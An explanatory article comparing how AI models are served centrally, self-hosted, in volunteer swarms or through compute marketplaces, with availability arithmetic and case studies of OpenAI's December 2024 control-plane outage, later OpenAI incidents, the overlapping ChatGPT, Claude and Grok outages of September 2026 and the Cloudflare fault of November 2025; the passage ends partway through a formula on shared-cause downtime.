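# Central and distributed serving of AI models: how security and reliability differ

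## How AI models are served, and who holds the hardware, the weights and the data

Serving an AI model means running a trained model to answer people's requests. In central serving, one operator runs the model on servers it controls, and users send requests over a network. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. In distributed serving, the model runs on computers that belong to several independent owners. A person or firm can also self-host, running a whole model on their own hardware. The arrangement determines what happens when a machine breaks, who can alter the model, and who can read what users type into it.

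To see the differences, suppose a lawyer pastes in a client's contract of about 3,000 tokens and asks for a summary.

### Inside the model

Software cuts the contract into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The embeddings pass through the model's layers in order. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had up to 96 layers, according to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each layer applies its weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change during serving. It then passes the next layer an activation, which is a list of numbers for each token. The software uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

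Much of a layer's work consists in relating each token to the ones before it, an operation that engineers call attention. Repeating that work on the whole contract for every new word of the summary would be wasteful. So each layer stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, and reads them back at later steps. This store is the attention cache, or "KV cache" in most engineering papers. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

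2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *S* × *b*

where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of key-value heads (units of attention that work side by side), *D* the length of each stored list, *S* the number of tokens and *b* the bytes per number. A typical model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 such heads and lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each, which comes to 320 KiB per token. The lawyer's contract takes up nearly 1 GiB. A prompt of 128,000 tokens needs about 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

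The cache is held in the memory of the machine that computed it. If that machine fails halfway through the summary, another has to rebuild the cache before it can continue. Operators also reuse a stored cache for requests that open with the same text, to avoid repeating the computation.

### Central serving

The lawyer's browser or app is the client. In central serving, it is usually a strongly connected client, which means it holds no model and cannot generate text without a live connection to the operator's server.

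The request first reaches the network edge, the operator's outermost machines. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) describes this stage for spoken requests. Cloudflare, a network company, directs the opening request to a cluster of servers near the user. Relays forward the audio packets without decrypting them, and a server further inside the network completes the encryption handshake and decrypts the sound. Encryption therefore protects the request on its way to the operator but doesn't hide it from the operator.

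Serving a model involves several steps besides running it. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) mentions validation, safety classifiers that flag problem conversations, tokenisation, the choice of model and, after the answer, billing. When OpenAI introduced a model that writes about 1,000 tokens a second, these steps became the bottleneck, and users had to wait for ordinary processors before they could use the fast chips. The engineers responded by adding a persistent connection. While it is open, the server keeps the conversation's earlier inputs and outputs in memory, and the client sends only what is new. This makes long tasks faster, but it also means that a working copy of the conversation stays in the operator's memory between steps.

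These services run many copies of the model. *Cascade* (2026) defines an instance as the smallest unit of hardware that holds one complete set of weights, which may take several chips. A router picks an instance for the contract. If the lawyer asks a follow-up question, it helps to send it to the machine that already has the contract in its cache. Alibaba's production system, described in *RTP-LLM* (2026), does this whenever that machine has room. Routers rely on periodic reports of each instance's queue and memory. According to *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026), these reports may be out of date by the time the router acts on them, especially when demand is shifting.

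The summary streams back to the lawyer, but the provider may keep a record of the exchange. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it.

The operator normally keeps the weights to itself. Running the model on users' own devices would be a simple way to keep their prompts private, but *SpliTEE* (2026) points out that this does not suit providers who want to protect their weights as intellectual property, as providers of the best-performing models do. Because every user depends on the operator's copies, the operator can replace the model for all of them at once.

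A company that serves a model centrally controls the servers but often does not own them, and the owner can withdraw the machines, though it cannot change the model. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, rents most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 also from SpaceX, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic uses its own software to assign work to the different suppliers' chips, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. It still warns in the prospectus that the cloud suppliers, which compete with it, could put their own needs first. Either side may end the May 2026 agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

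### Two meanings of "distributed"

Engineers often call a central service distributed because a large model may not fit on one chip, or even on one server, and has to be split across several. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported a set-up of 320 chips. The chips form 80 groups of four, and each group handles its own requests. But the model's specialised components are spread over all 320 chips, so a request in one group also uses weights stored in others. The developer's more recent system, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), goes further and uses separate groups of machines to read images, process the prompt and write the answer.

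One operator controls all of these chips. The same staff can log in to every one of them, and a single decision can change what they all run. Serving is distributed, as opposed to central, when the hardware has many owners, so a dozen home computers with different owners qualify but DeepSeek's 320 chips do not. Distributed training, in which scattered computers jointly produce the weights, is a separate process with its own problems.

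### Self-hosting

The lawyer's firm could run the model itself. It would need open weights, which a developer has published for download, and a machine with enough memory. Even a large model can fit on one server. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a model with 284 billion weights running on a server with four accelerator cards, each with two chips that have about 64 GiB of memory apiece. One long command can start such a service. The command in *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) launches DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight chips through vLLM, an open-source serving program, and allows prompts of up to about a million tokens. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can then connect to the firm's server instead.

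The contract now travels over the office network to the firm's server, and the summary comes back the same way. The firm owns the hardware and holds a full copy of the weights, and no outside company handles the text. Only the firm can update the model, because the developer cannot change files on the firm's disk, so corrections arrive only when somebody at the firm installs them. The firm is also solely responsible for the jobs that a central operator does around the model, such as checking who is allowed to connect.

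Each self-hosted copy has a single owner, so on its own it is a small central service. But the firms that run the same open weights together form a distributed arrangement, because a fault at one firm leaves the copies at the others working.

### Swarm inference

Most people do not have a server with eight accelerator chips. Swarm inference avoids the need for one by placing only some of the model's layers on each participant's computer. *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known example, Petals, which runs on volunteers' computers.

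In such a swarm, the lawyer's computer splits the contract into tokens, looks up their embeddings, and finds a chain of servers that together hold every layer. The first server runs its layers on the embeddings, the second continues from the resulting activations, and so on down the chain. Each server keeps the attention cache for its own layers. The output of the final layer returns to the lawyer's computer, which picks the next token and sends it through the same chain. With ten servers in the chain, a 300-token summary requires other people's machines to run their layers about 3,000 times in total.

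Participants in a swarm can do without a central directory by announcing what they hold in a distributed hash table, a lookup table they store among themselves. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system in which each computer also publishes its current speed and network delays every second or two, so the software can find the fastest chain for each request. Because sending activations between distant computers can take much longer than the computation itself, the system's planner keeps each chain short and within one region where possible.

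Each owner in a swarm has their own hardware and holds part of the model's weights. If a lawyer submits a contract, the text stays on the lawyer's computer, but the numbers sent to other servers are computed directly from it. Petals tells its users that other people will process their data in the public swarm, and recommends a private swarm among trusted people for anything sensitive. Each server's owner decides which layers that server loads, so no participant can replace the model for everyone, but a dishonest owner can load altered layers. A user who wants a customised version trains and keeps a small set of extra weights, which leaves the servers' layers unchanged.

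### A marketplace of independent nodes

A model small enough to run on one good graphics card does not need to be split across machines. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a market in which each node runs a whole model and its owner, called a worker, earns money for the work. The worker publishes a signed quote listing a price, the hardware and the available models. The requester names a model, a deadline and a maximum price, and states whether outside machines may read the data. A gateway matches the two. Before any work starts, the gateway signs a record of the job that includes a digest of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights file changes.

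The worker runs the model and returns the summary, and both worker and gateway sign a receipt. After they sign, a public random number determines whether an auditor will check the job. The payment stays on hold for some days, and a settler releases it if there is no dispute. A worker caught cheating loses all payments still on hold.

Lin and Zhang acknowledge that the owner of an ordinary worker machine can read the prompts it receives. They would limit the open tier, which uses outside workers, to jobs whose requesters have agreed to this. They would not offer a confidential tier until hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner is ready. A client's contract is poorly suited to the open tier. Auditing increases the exposure because the service has to keep the original input for as long as someone may still need to check the job.

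Spreading the hardware does not by itself spread control. Lin and Zhang expect one operator to run their market's gateway, accounts and audits at first and to hand these over in stages. BeeNet, the early live version they describe, is at the first stage, in which outsiders supply computers and the operator does the rest. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to do without such an operator from the start. In their system, WWW.Serve, a request enters the queue of one provider's node, which either answers it or passes it to another provider. A lottery picks the second provider, with better odds for those who have staked more credits. Providers choose their own models and hardware, and remain anonymous. Wang, Xia and colleagues count the removal of single points of failure among the benefits of decentralisation, and WWW.Serve indeed has no central gateway that could fail. However, a lawyer who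 sends a contract through the system does not know who will read it. It may pass through two strangers' machines, or three when the network sends the same request to two providers to compare their answers.

### Three measures

A failure domain is the set of components that one fault takes down together. Servers on one power supply form a failure domain, and so do servers in different countries that load the same faulty settings file. A single point of control is one party that can change, restrict or stop the model for everyone who uses it. Data-flow exposure is a place on the path of a request or an answer where someone other than the user can read it or infer its contents.

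A design can do well on one of these and badly on another, as the four designs do.

| Design | Failure domain | Single point of control | Data-flow exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central serving | One instance, or the whole service if a shared part such as the router fails | The operator | The operator's servers and logs |
| Self-hosting | The firm's server, for that firm only | None across firms | None outside the firm, if the server is closed to outsiders |
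| Swarm inference | Every chain that runs through the failed computer, until a replacement takes over | None over the layers that owners load | Every server in the chain, through activations |
| Marketplace | One worker's jobs, or all jobs if a sole gateway fails | The gateway's operator, where there is one | The worker's owner, and any stored copy for audits |

### Chains, copies and availability

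AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, defines availability as the share of total time in which a service performs its agreed function. An availability of 99% allows 3 days and 15 hours of outage a year, and 99.999% allows about 5 minutes.

Let *a* be the availability of one part, say one computer. If *n* such parts form a chain and all of them must work, the availability of the chain is

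*a*ⁿ

If instead there are *r* copies of a part and any one of them will do, the service fails only when all the copies are down at once. The availability is then

1 − (1 − *a*)ʳ

Both formulas assume that the parts fail independently of each other.

A swarm combines the two. If a chain has ten stages, each on a single computer that is available 99% of the time, the whole chain works only 0.99¹⁰ of the time, or about 90.4%. Adding just a few copies of each stage largely fixes this.

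| Copies of each stage | Computers | Availability | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90.4% | about 35 days |
| 2 | 20 | 99.9% | about 9 hours |
| 3 | 30 | 99.999% | about 5 minutes |

The last row holds only if any copy of a stage can replace any other. Thirty computers in three fixed chains of ten would be available about 99.91% of the time, with nearly eight hours of outage a year, because one failed computer makes the other nine in its chain unusable. Tong and colleagues' system can join stages from different copies of the model into one chain. It does this mainly to balance the load, but judging by these figures, it should also improve reliability considerably.

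Splitting a model across fewer computers also improves availability. Borzunov and colleagues stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, so a model that would have needed 44 small computers fits on 22. If each computer is available 99% of the time and there are no spare copies, this raises the model's availability from about 64% to 80%. The marketplace has a clear advantage for any model that fits on one machine, because it doesn't have to split the model at all. Three computers that each hold the whole model reach 99.9999% availability, more than the thirty in the table. Home computers will not usually be available 99% of the time. Lin and Zhang assume 90%, at which three whole copies give 99.9%. A ten-stage swarm of such computers would work about 35% of the time with one copy of each stage, and 99% of the time with three.

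A central service also depends on a series of parts: the edge, the checks, the router and the model must all work for the lawyer to get a summary. Spare model instances do not help if the only router in front of them is down. In an AWS example, a service with 99.99% availability that depends on two others with the same availability can reach 99.97% at best.

The weakest assumption behind all these figures is that machines fail independently. Home computers in one time zone tend to go offline at the same hours, and servers under one operator often run the same software. Lin and Zhang therefore advise spreading copies over separate power supplies and networks, and judging a network by its measured completion rates rather than by the formula. A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several components meant to back each other up, and it limits availability no matter how many copies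 there are. If such a fault is present for 0.1% of the year, the service is down for almost nine hours.

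## The OpenAI outage of December 2024, when one configuration change stopped every service

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or nearly failed, including ChatGPT, the video generator Sora and the API through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The last service took more than four hours to recover. The cause was a monitoring program that engineers had installed across the company's servers to make the service more reliable, not an attack or a product launch. OpenAI's post-mortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), gives enough detail to follow the failure step by step.

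### Control plane and data plane

OpenAI runs hundreds of clusters around the world. A cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, that the open-source program Kubernetes manages as a unit. Kubernetes divides each cluster into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane does the work that users see, such as running a model on a prompt. The control plane manages the nodes, deciding which program runs where and starting a replacement when a machine fails. Engineers and programs change the cluster or look up its state by sending requests to the control plane's API servers.

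A cluster can normally keep running for a while without its control plane. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, explains from experience at the hosting company Render that without it, engineers can't install new code and the cluster stops replacing failed machines. But programs already running carry on as before. If that had happened on 11 December, most users wouldn't have noticed a problem.

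Programs in a cluster move between nodes, so they look each other up by name using the domain name system (DNS), which turns a program's name into its current network address. In OpenAI's clusters, DNS depended on the control plane, so when the control plane went down, servers that were otherwise able to work could not find one another.

### Why the tests passed

The new program was a telemetry service, which collects measurements of how a system is running. Its settings made every node in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources as the cluster grew. OpenAI doesn't specify the request, but Mauskop describes a common one. A telemetry program usually runs one copy per node, and each copy may start by requesting a list of the programs on its own node. Kubernetes does not index its records by node, so it has to list every program in the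 cluster and then discard those on other nodes.

If a cluster has *n* nodes and each request costs an amount proportional to *n*, the total load is proportional to

*n* × *n* = *n*²

A cluster of 2,000 nodes would then have to handle 400 times the load of a 100-node cluster, although it is only 20 times as large. OpenAI's largest clusters had thousands of nodes.

On 10 December engineers installed the program on a staging cluster, reserved for tests, and it worked as expected because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. The engineers had also checked processor and memory use on every cluster, to make sure the new program would leave enough for other programs, but they did not check the load on the API servers.

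Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) classes this as saturation, in which a system reaches the limit of what it can handle. Saturation is hard to catch in advance because each program can pass all its functional tests. The blog adds that even a trial on live traffic can't reveal a problem that occurs only under full load. That is generally true, but here the load depended on the size of each cluster, not on how many clusters had the program, so a trial on one of the largest clusters would probably have exposed the fault if the engineers had waited long enough.

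### How cached addresses hid the fault

They would have had to wait because each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers. When a control plane failed, the programs in that cluster kept using the stored addresses, most of which were still correct. Services began to fail only as the stored answers expired, over about 20 minutes. Meanwhile, the automatic rollout continued to other clusters. OpenAI's rollout process monitored the health of the services, which still looked good, but did not monitor the clusters closely enough.

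| Time on 11 December (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 pm | Engineers approve the change and the automatic deployment starts |
| 2:51 pm | The change begins to reach clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Engineers identify the cause; users begin to see minor problems |
| 3:20 pm | The change has reached every cluster |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
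| 3:40 pm | Greatest impact on users |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:01 pm | ChatGPT and Sora recover fully |
| 7:38 pm | The API and the last clusters recover |

The post-mortem's main text gives 3:12 pm as the time of deployment, which would mean the alerts came within a minute. According to its timeline, however, the change began reaching clusters at 2:51 pm, 22 minutes before the alerts. By then, about three-quarters of the rollout period had passed. The disruption to users peaked 20 minutes after the last cluster received the change, which matches how long the addresses stayed cached.

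The failure got worse once the caches had emptied, because every lookup then went to the DNS servers and put still more load on the control plane.

### Locked out of the repair

By 3:16 pm the engineers had identified the problem and knew they had to remove the telemetry service to fix it. But removing a program from a Kubernetes cluster requires a request to its API servers, which were too overloaded to respond. The first cluster did not recover for another 80 minutes.

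To reduce the overload, engineers took three measures at once. They made the clusters smaller to lower the number of requests, blocked network access to the Kubernetes administrative interface to stop new resource-intensive requests, and gave the API servers more capacity. This restored enough control for them to remove the telemetry service, and the clusters began to recover immediately. Some took longer because many programs restarted and tried to download what they needed at the same time, which overloaded the system again.

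Surfing Complexity describes a similar problem at Facebook in 2021, when a network failure cut engineers off from their data centres and the loss of DNS broke many of the tools they would have used to investigate. Improvised repairs are also risky. Mauskop suspects that adding capacity to the API servers may have involved restarting the machines that ran OpenAI's DNS servers, which could not start again while the API servers were down.

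A later fault suggests how much the lockout delayed recovery. On 24 June 2025, a wrong network rule sent requests for chat completions, one of the API's main functions, to the wrong servers, and most of them failed. Engineers could still reach the controls, and according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), they removed the rule and restored normal service within 13 minutes.

### The trigger and the coupling

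OpenAI names the telemetry settings as the root cause. The Kubernetes engineer who blogs at ahmet.im disagrees, calling the rollout only a trigger and blaming the link between DNS and the control plane. The engineer is also puzzled that OpenAI's DNS servers did not keep returning old addresses, since CoreDNS, a common DNS program for Kubernetes, does so even when it can't reach the API servers.

Mauskop's explanation is that CoreDNS needs the API servers when it starts, but not for each lookup afterwards. One popular set-up tool runs CoreDNS on the control plane's own machines by default, so an overload there can force it to restart when the API servers are least able to respond. In January 2022, Render's engineers rebooted such machines during an overload, and requests to running services began to fail. They then moved DNS to the data plane. In May 2024 a telemetry service overwhelmed several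 of Render's control planes at once, much as at OpenAI seven months later, but the running services kept working.

Render's second incident is good evidence that the DNS link turned a control plane failure into an outage for users. Removing that link protects only against control plane failures. A bad change can also reach the data plane directly, in which case the speed of the rollout matters more.

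OpenAI's list of remedies covers both. The company said it would:

- release all infrastructure changes in phases, and monitor both the services and the clusters, including their control planes;
- inject faults deliberately, by running the data plane without the control plane and by releasing bad changes to see whether its systems detect and reverse them;
- build "break-glass" access, an emergency route by which engineers can always reach the API servers;
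- stop relying on the control plane for the lookups that running services need;
- speed up recovery, with better caching, limits on simultaneous downloads and regular drills in which engineers replace a whole cluster.

A phased rollout installs a change on a few clusters, waits, and continues only if they stay healthy. The engineer at ahmet.im describes a typical rollout that updates production clusters one region at a time, with a wait of 30 to 60 minutes between regions. OpenAI's alerts came 22 minutes after the first clusters received the change, so even a 30-minute wait would have confined the fault to one region, if that region had a cluster large enough to fail.

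A rollout to ten regions with an hour's wait between them takes nine hours, and an urgent security fix would take just as long unless engineers bypass the process. Surfing Complexity notes that a fault in a small part of the fleet also produces a weaker signal. If engineers find the fault late, they may struggle to connect it with a change they made hours earlier.

### The same pattern in 2025 and 2026

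Some of these lessons had already come up a week before the outage, when a faulty setting in the global load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, stopped every API request for four minutes. Later that day, after an upgrade to the DNS cache, OpenAI's identity system lost its connection to the cache, and requests to the API and ChatGPT stalled for 30 seconds. OpenAI's *API & ChatGPT Performance Degradation* (2024) reports that the company was already working on tests to find hidden dependence on that cache.

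At least eight of OpenAI's outages in 2025 and 2026 began with a change to its own software or settings. The one most similar to the 2024 outage was on 2 June 2026. A new configuration made an internal service connect repeatedly to a shared system, and the connections used up that system's capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT logins failed, and Codex, the company's coding agent, turned away users as if they had exceeded their limits. The disruption lasted over two hours. The remedies included canary deployments, in which a small part of the fleet receives a change first.

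On 3 February 2026 a configuration change again passed its staging tests and failed in production. Users who could not log in kept trying, and OpenAI (2026) found that the extra traffic slowed the distribution of settings, so one region recovered two hours after most of the others. On 25 July engineers withdrew a faulty configuration, but a bug prevented them from blocking it properly, and an automatic process reinstalled it about an hour and a half later. The company had promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure changes 19 months earlier. OpenAI (2026) now planned longer testing and monitoring to reveal problems before a change reached every user.

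Emergency access was also still incomplete six months after the 2024 outage. On the night of 9 June 2025, an automatic operating system update on many of the servers that run OpenAI's models restarted their network software and erased their routes, the instructions for where to send data, so the servers lost their network connections. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI partly blamed the lack of break-glass tools for reconnecting the servers. These tools were different from the emergency access it had promised in December. Separating the control plane from the data plane would not have helped, because the update hit the data plane directly. OpenAI turned off automatic daily updates on these servers.

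There are also signs of improvement. None of three later faults locked engineers out of the whole fleet. On 12 February 2026, a deployment deleted a routing file in clusters that served most ChatGPT traffic, and the success rate for conversation requests fell by about 35%. Engineers paused the rollout before it reached other clusters, which kept working, and OpenAI (2026) reported full recovery within 20 minutes. Engineers needed about 40 minutes to reverse a traffic-routing mistake on 14 July (OpenAI, 2026) and about half an hour to clear up mismatched login settings on 19 August (OpenAI, 2026).

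Some outages had causes other than a bad change. OpenAI (2026) attributed one on 10 February to demand that exceeded the available capacity, and OpenAI (2025) traced widespread login failures on 28 August 2025 to a slow database. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports roughly 166 incidents on OpenAI's status page in about nine months. The OpenAI write-ups cited here cover only a small part of that total, so they can't establish what share of all incidents came from bad changes.

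One of the largest recent outages involved routine work on a shared part. On 21 November 2026, a single maintenance job disabled both database copies that OpenAI's login system reads from, so the second could not take over for the first. During the 211-minute outage, up to 75% of requests to ChatGPT and the API failed (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*).

### One failure domain and one repair team

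OpenAI's hundreds of clusters were in different places, so they were largely separate failure domains for a power cut or a broken cable. But they were a single failure domain for a software change, because one deployment process reached them all within half an hour. The disruption of 11 December lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, about 0.05% of a year. If it counts as a full outage, OpenAI's availability for the year could not have exceeded about 99.95%, however many clusters it had.

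Independent owners would not all have installed the telemetry service in the same half hour. If a self-hosting program such as vLLM had a faulty update, some firms would install it that day and others weeks later, so the first firms affected could warn the others. But each affected firm would have to notice the fault, find the cause and repair its own server, and some firms have no one who can do this. At OpenAI, one team had access to every cluster. That team identified the cause three minutes after the first alert, began moving traffic to healthy clusters 11 minutes later, and repaired the whole fleet the same evening without users having to install anything.

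That advantage extends only to what the operator controls. On 26 December 2024 a power failure at a cloud supplier's data centre disabled databases that ChatGPT, Sora and much of the API needed, and more than 90% of requests to these services failed. OpenAI kept copies of the databases in other regions, but the supplier had to switch to them manually. ChatGPT took 7 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, much longer than OpenAI had needed to undo its own mistake two weeks before. In *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024), OpenAI promised to add a layer under its own control so that it could switch faster. On 23 July 2026 a supplier's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended, and then the supplier's automatic defences against attack blocked legitimate traffic. OpenAI moved requests to other regions, but its services still took nearly seven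 hours to recover fully (OpenAI, 2026).

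## The morning ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at overlapping times. Grok is the chatbot of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many organisations keep one of these services as a backup for another, but Duke University's IT department reported problems with both Claude and OpenAI's services on its status page that day (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026). Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that all three services rarely go down at once. A backup is useful only if it works when the main service fails, so it matters whether these outages had a common cause.

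### What the companies reported

Grok was down the longest, for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" and apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its chips. Musk promised corrective action, but the company did not say what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

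Anthropic posted its first notice about Claude within minutes of the trouble at Grok. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) shows that Anthropic had identified the cause 15 minutes after that notice, and that by 8:25 am Pacific time only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still had problems. The disruption ended at 9:16. In Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*, a spokesperson attributed a partial outage to an "infrastructure issue". Anthropic declined to tell WIRED any more.

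OpenAI's problems began more than an hour later. A spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users from about 7:43 until engineers fixed it at about 8:17. OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI has since published a write-up of the incident.

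The reported times conflict, especially for OpenAI.

| Service | Reported start (Pacific) | Reported end (Pacific) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23, 6:26 or "around 6:30" | 9:16 |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:30 (user reports), 7:43 (spokesperson) or 7:58 (status page) | 8:17 (spokesperson), 9:15 (press report) or 9:55 (status page) |

The reported times conflict partly because a status page shows when staff posted a notice, not when the fault began. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's record, puts the first notice 15 minutes after the start time the spokesperson gave. Claude's and Grok's first notices were only a few minutes apart, so their order can't establish which service failed first.

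The length of the overlap is uncertain for the same reason. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services were affected at once for 93 minutes, from 7:43, when OpenAI's routing error began, to 9:16, when Claude recovered. If ChatGPT's outage ended at 8:17, the overlap was only 34 minutes.

### Shared hardware in Memphis

Anthropic buys computing capacity from SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity across two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. The near-identical start times, the apology to partners and Anthropic's mention of infrastructure are all consistent with a fault in Memphis that affected both Grok and Claude.

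It is less clear how one fault would have reached both Claude and Grok. Anthropic rented all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, the older site, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX leased out the site after failing to make it work for its own models. The site had an ageing network and mixed chip generations, and its links to two other campuses more than ten miles away were too slow. If Grok no longer used Colossus 1, a fault confined to that site should have affected Claude but not Grok. A fault at Colossus II, or in power or network equipment that serves both sites, could have affected both models. SpaceXAI did not identify the building in its apology.

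Claude also recovered 49 minutes before Grok, and some Claude models came back much earlier than others. A shared fault is still possible, because Anthropic rents machines from several suppliers and can move work between them. When a network fault disrupted two Claude models in March 2026, engineers fixed the problem by moving the affected work to healthy machines, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026). But a fault in Anthropic's own software could also have produced a similar staged recovery.

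OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's outage to a routing error and did not blame a supplier, so a fault in Memphis would not directly explain it.

### Users moving from one service to another

ITPro reports another theory, from users of the social network X: when Grok and Claude failed, their users switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024. ChatGPT was down for nearly three hours one morning, and Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity failed at about the same time, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity cited a surge in requests.

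A surge could also make a routing mistake worse. In OpenAI's outage of 14 July 2026, a faulty configuration concentrated web traffic on a small part of the available capacity, overloading it. The same mistake would cause more failures if more users were arriving.

The timing is a problem for this theory, though. OpenAI reported a fix at 8:17, when Grok was still down and two Claude models still had errors. If displaced users had been the main cause, correcting a route should not have been enough. Displaced users may have contributed to the later errors, but they probably don't explain the first two failures, because Claude and Grok failed too close together for many people to have noticed one outage and moved to the other service.

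### Coincidence

ChatGPT's overlap with the other two could easily be a coincidence. According to Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), OpenAI's API had ten incidents in September 2026, and at least one was open during 41 of the month's 720 hours, about 6% of the time. If three unrelated services each had an open incident that often, all three would overlap by chance for about 1.6 hours a year. Pingoru counts incidents of any severity, but OpenAI also classed the 3 September incident as minor, according to Pulsetic's copy of its record.

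The close start times of Claude and Grok are harder to attribute to chance. Suppose Claude has ten incidents a month, spread at random. The probability that one starts within ten minutes of a given Grok outage is

10 × 20 ÷ 43,200 ≈ 0.5%

where 20 is the width of the window in minutes and 43,200 is the number of minutes in a 30-day month. That is about one in 200. Incidents do not occur at random, however. The outages began at about 9:30 am in New York, when many Americans start work and demand rises. Claude had also failed on a Monday morning ten days earlier, when users saw a "529 Overloaded" error, as The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* reports. And people notice the one morning when outages line up, not the many when they don't.

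Most likely, then, Claude and Grok shared a fault in Memphis and ChatGPT's routing error was separate, but this is still a guess. Xinhua reported the next day that public information had not confirmed a common cause, and WIRED found no reported outage at Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure that could have connected the three failures.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause is clear, companies cannot tell how likely such a failure is to happen again or how much their suppliers depend on the same infrastructure.

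### Cloudflare, a confirmed common cause

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut users off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time. Both services used Cloudflare's network, which sits between a website's visitors and its servers, filtering out attacks and delivering pages. In Cloudflare's post-mortem, chief executive Matthew Prince traced the failure to a change in database permissions.

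Cloudflare estimates whether each visitor is a person or a program. Its software bases the estimate on a file of "features", the properties of a request to consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to machines across its network. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database permissions so that the query could also read a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set to use, so it returned duplicate entries and the file doubled in size.

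The program that handles visitors' requests had room for 200 features. It normally needed about 60, but the faulty file contained more than 200. The program had no way to handle the excess, so it crashed, and visitors got an error page instead of the website.

At first the fault came and went because engineers were updating the database in stages. The query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on, and each good file brought the network back for a few minutes. The engineers suspected an attack, which delayed the diagnosis. They eventually stopped distributing new files and installed an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the trouble began, and the last systems recovered at 17:06.

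As in OpenAI's outage of December 2024, an automatic process had spread a bad file across an entire fleet. This time the fleet belonged to a supplier, Cloudflare, so the failure affected competing companies. A person who switched from ChatGPT to Claude was still relying on Cloudflare. Many of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to its control panel to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare check that had also failed.

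Some customers were still on an older version of the request-handling program, which did not crash on the faulty file but scored every visitor as a likely bot. Websites that blocked bots could therefore turn away real people. The two versions failed in different ways on the same bad data, which is a reason to run different software on machines meant to back each other up.

### What a shared cause does to a backup

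Suppose that a company uses two AI providers and that each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the year, which is about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that disables both at once, such as a fault at a common supplier. Let *q* be the share of time that each provider is down, *β* the part of that downtime with a shared cause, and *r* the number of providers. The share of time when all of them are down is approximately

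*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ʳ

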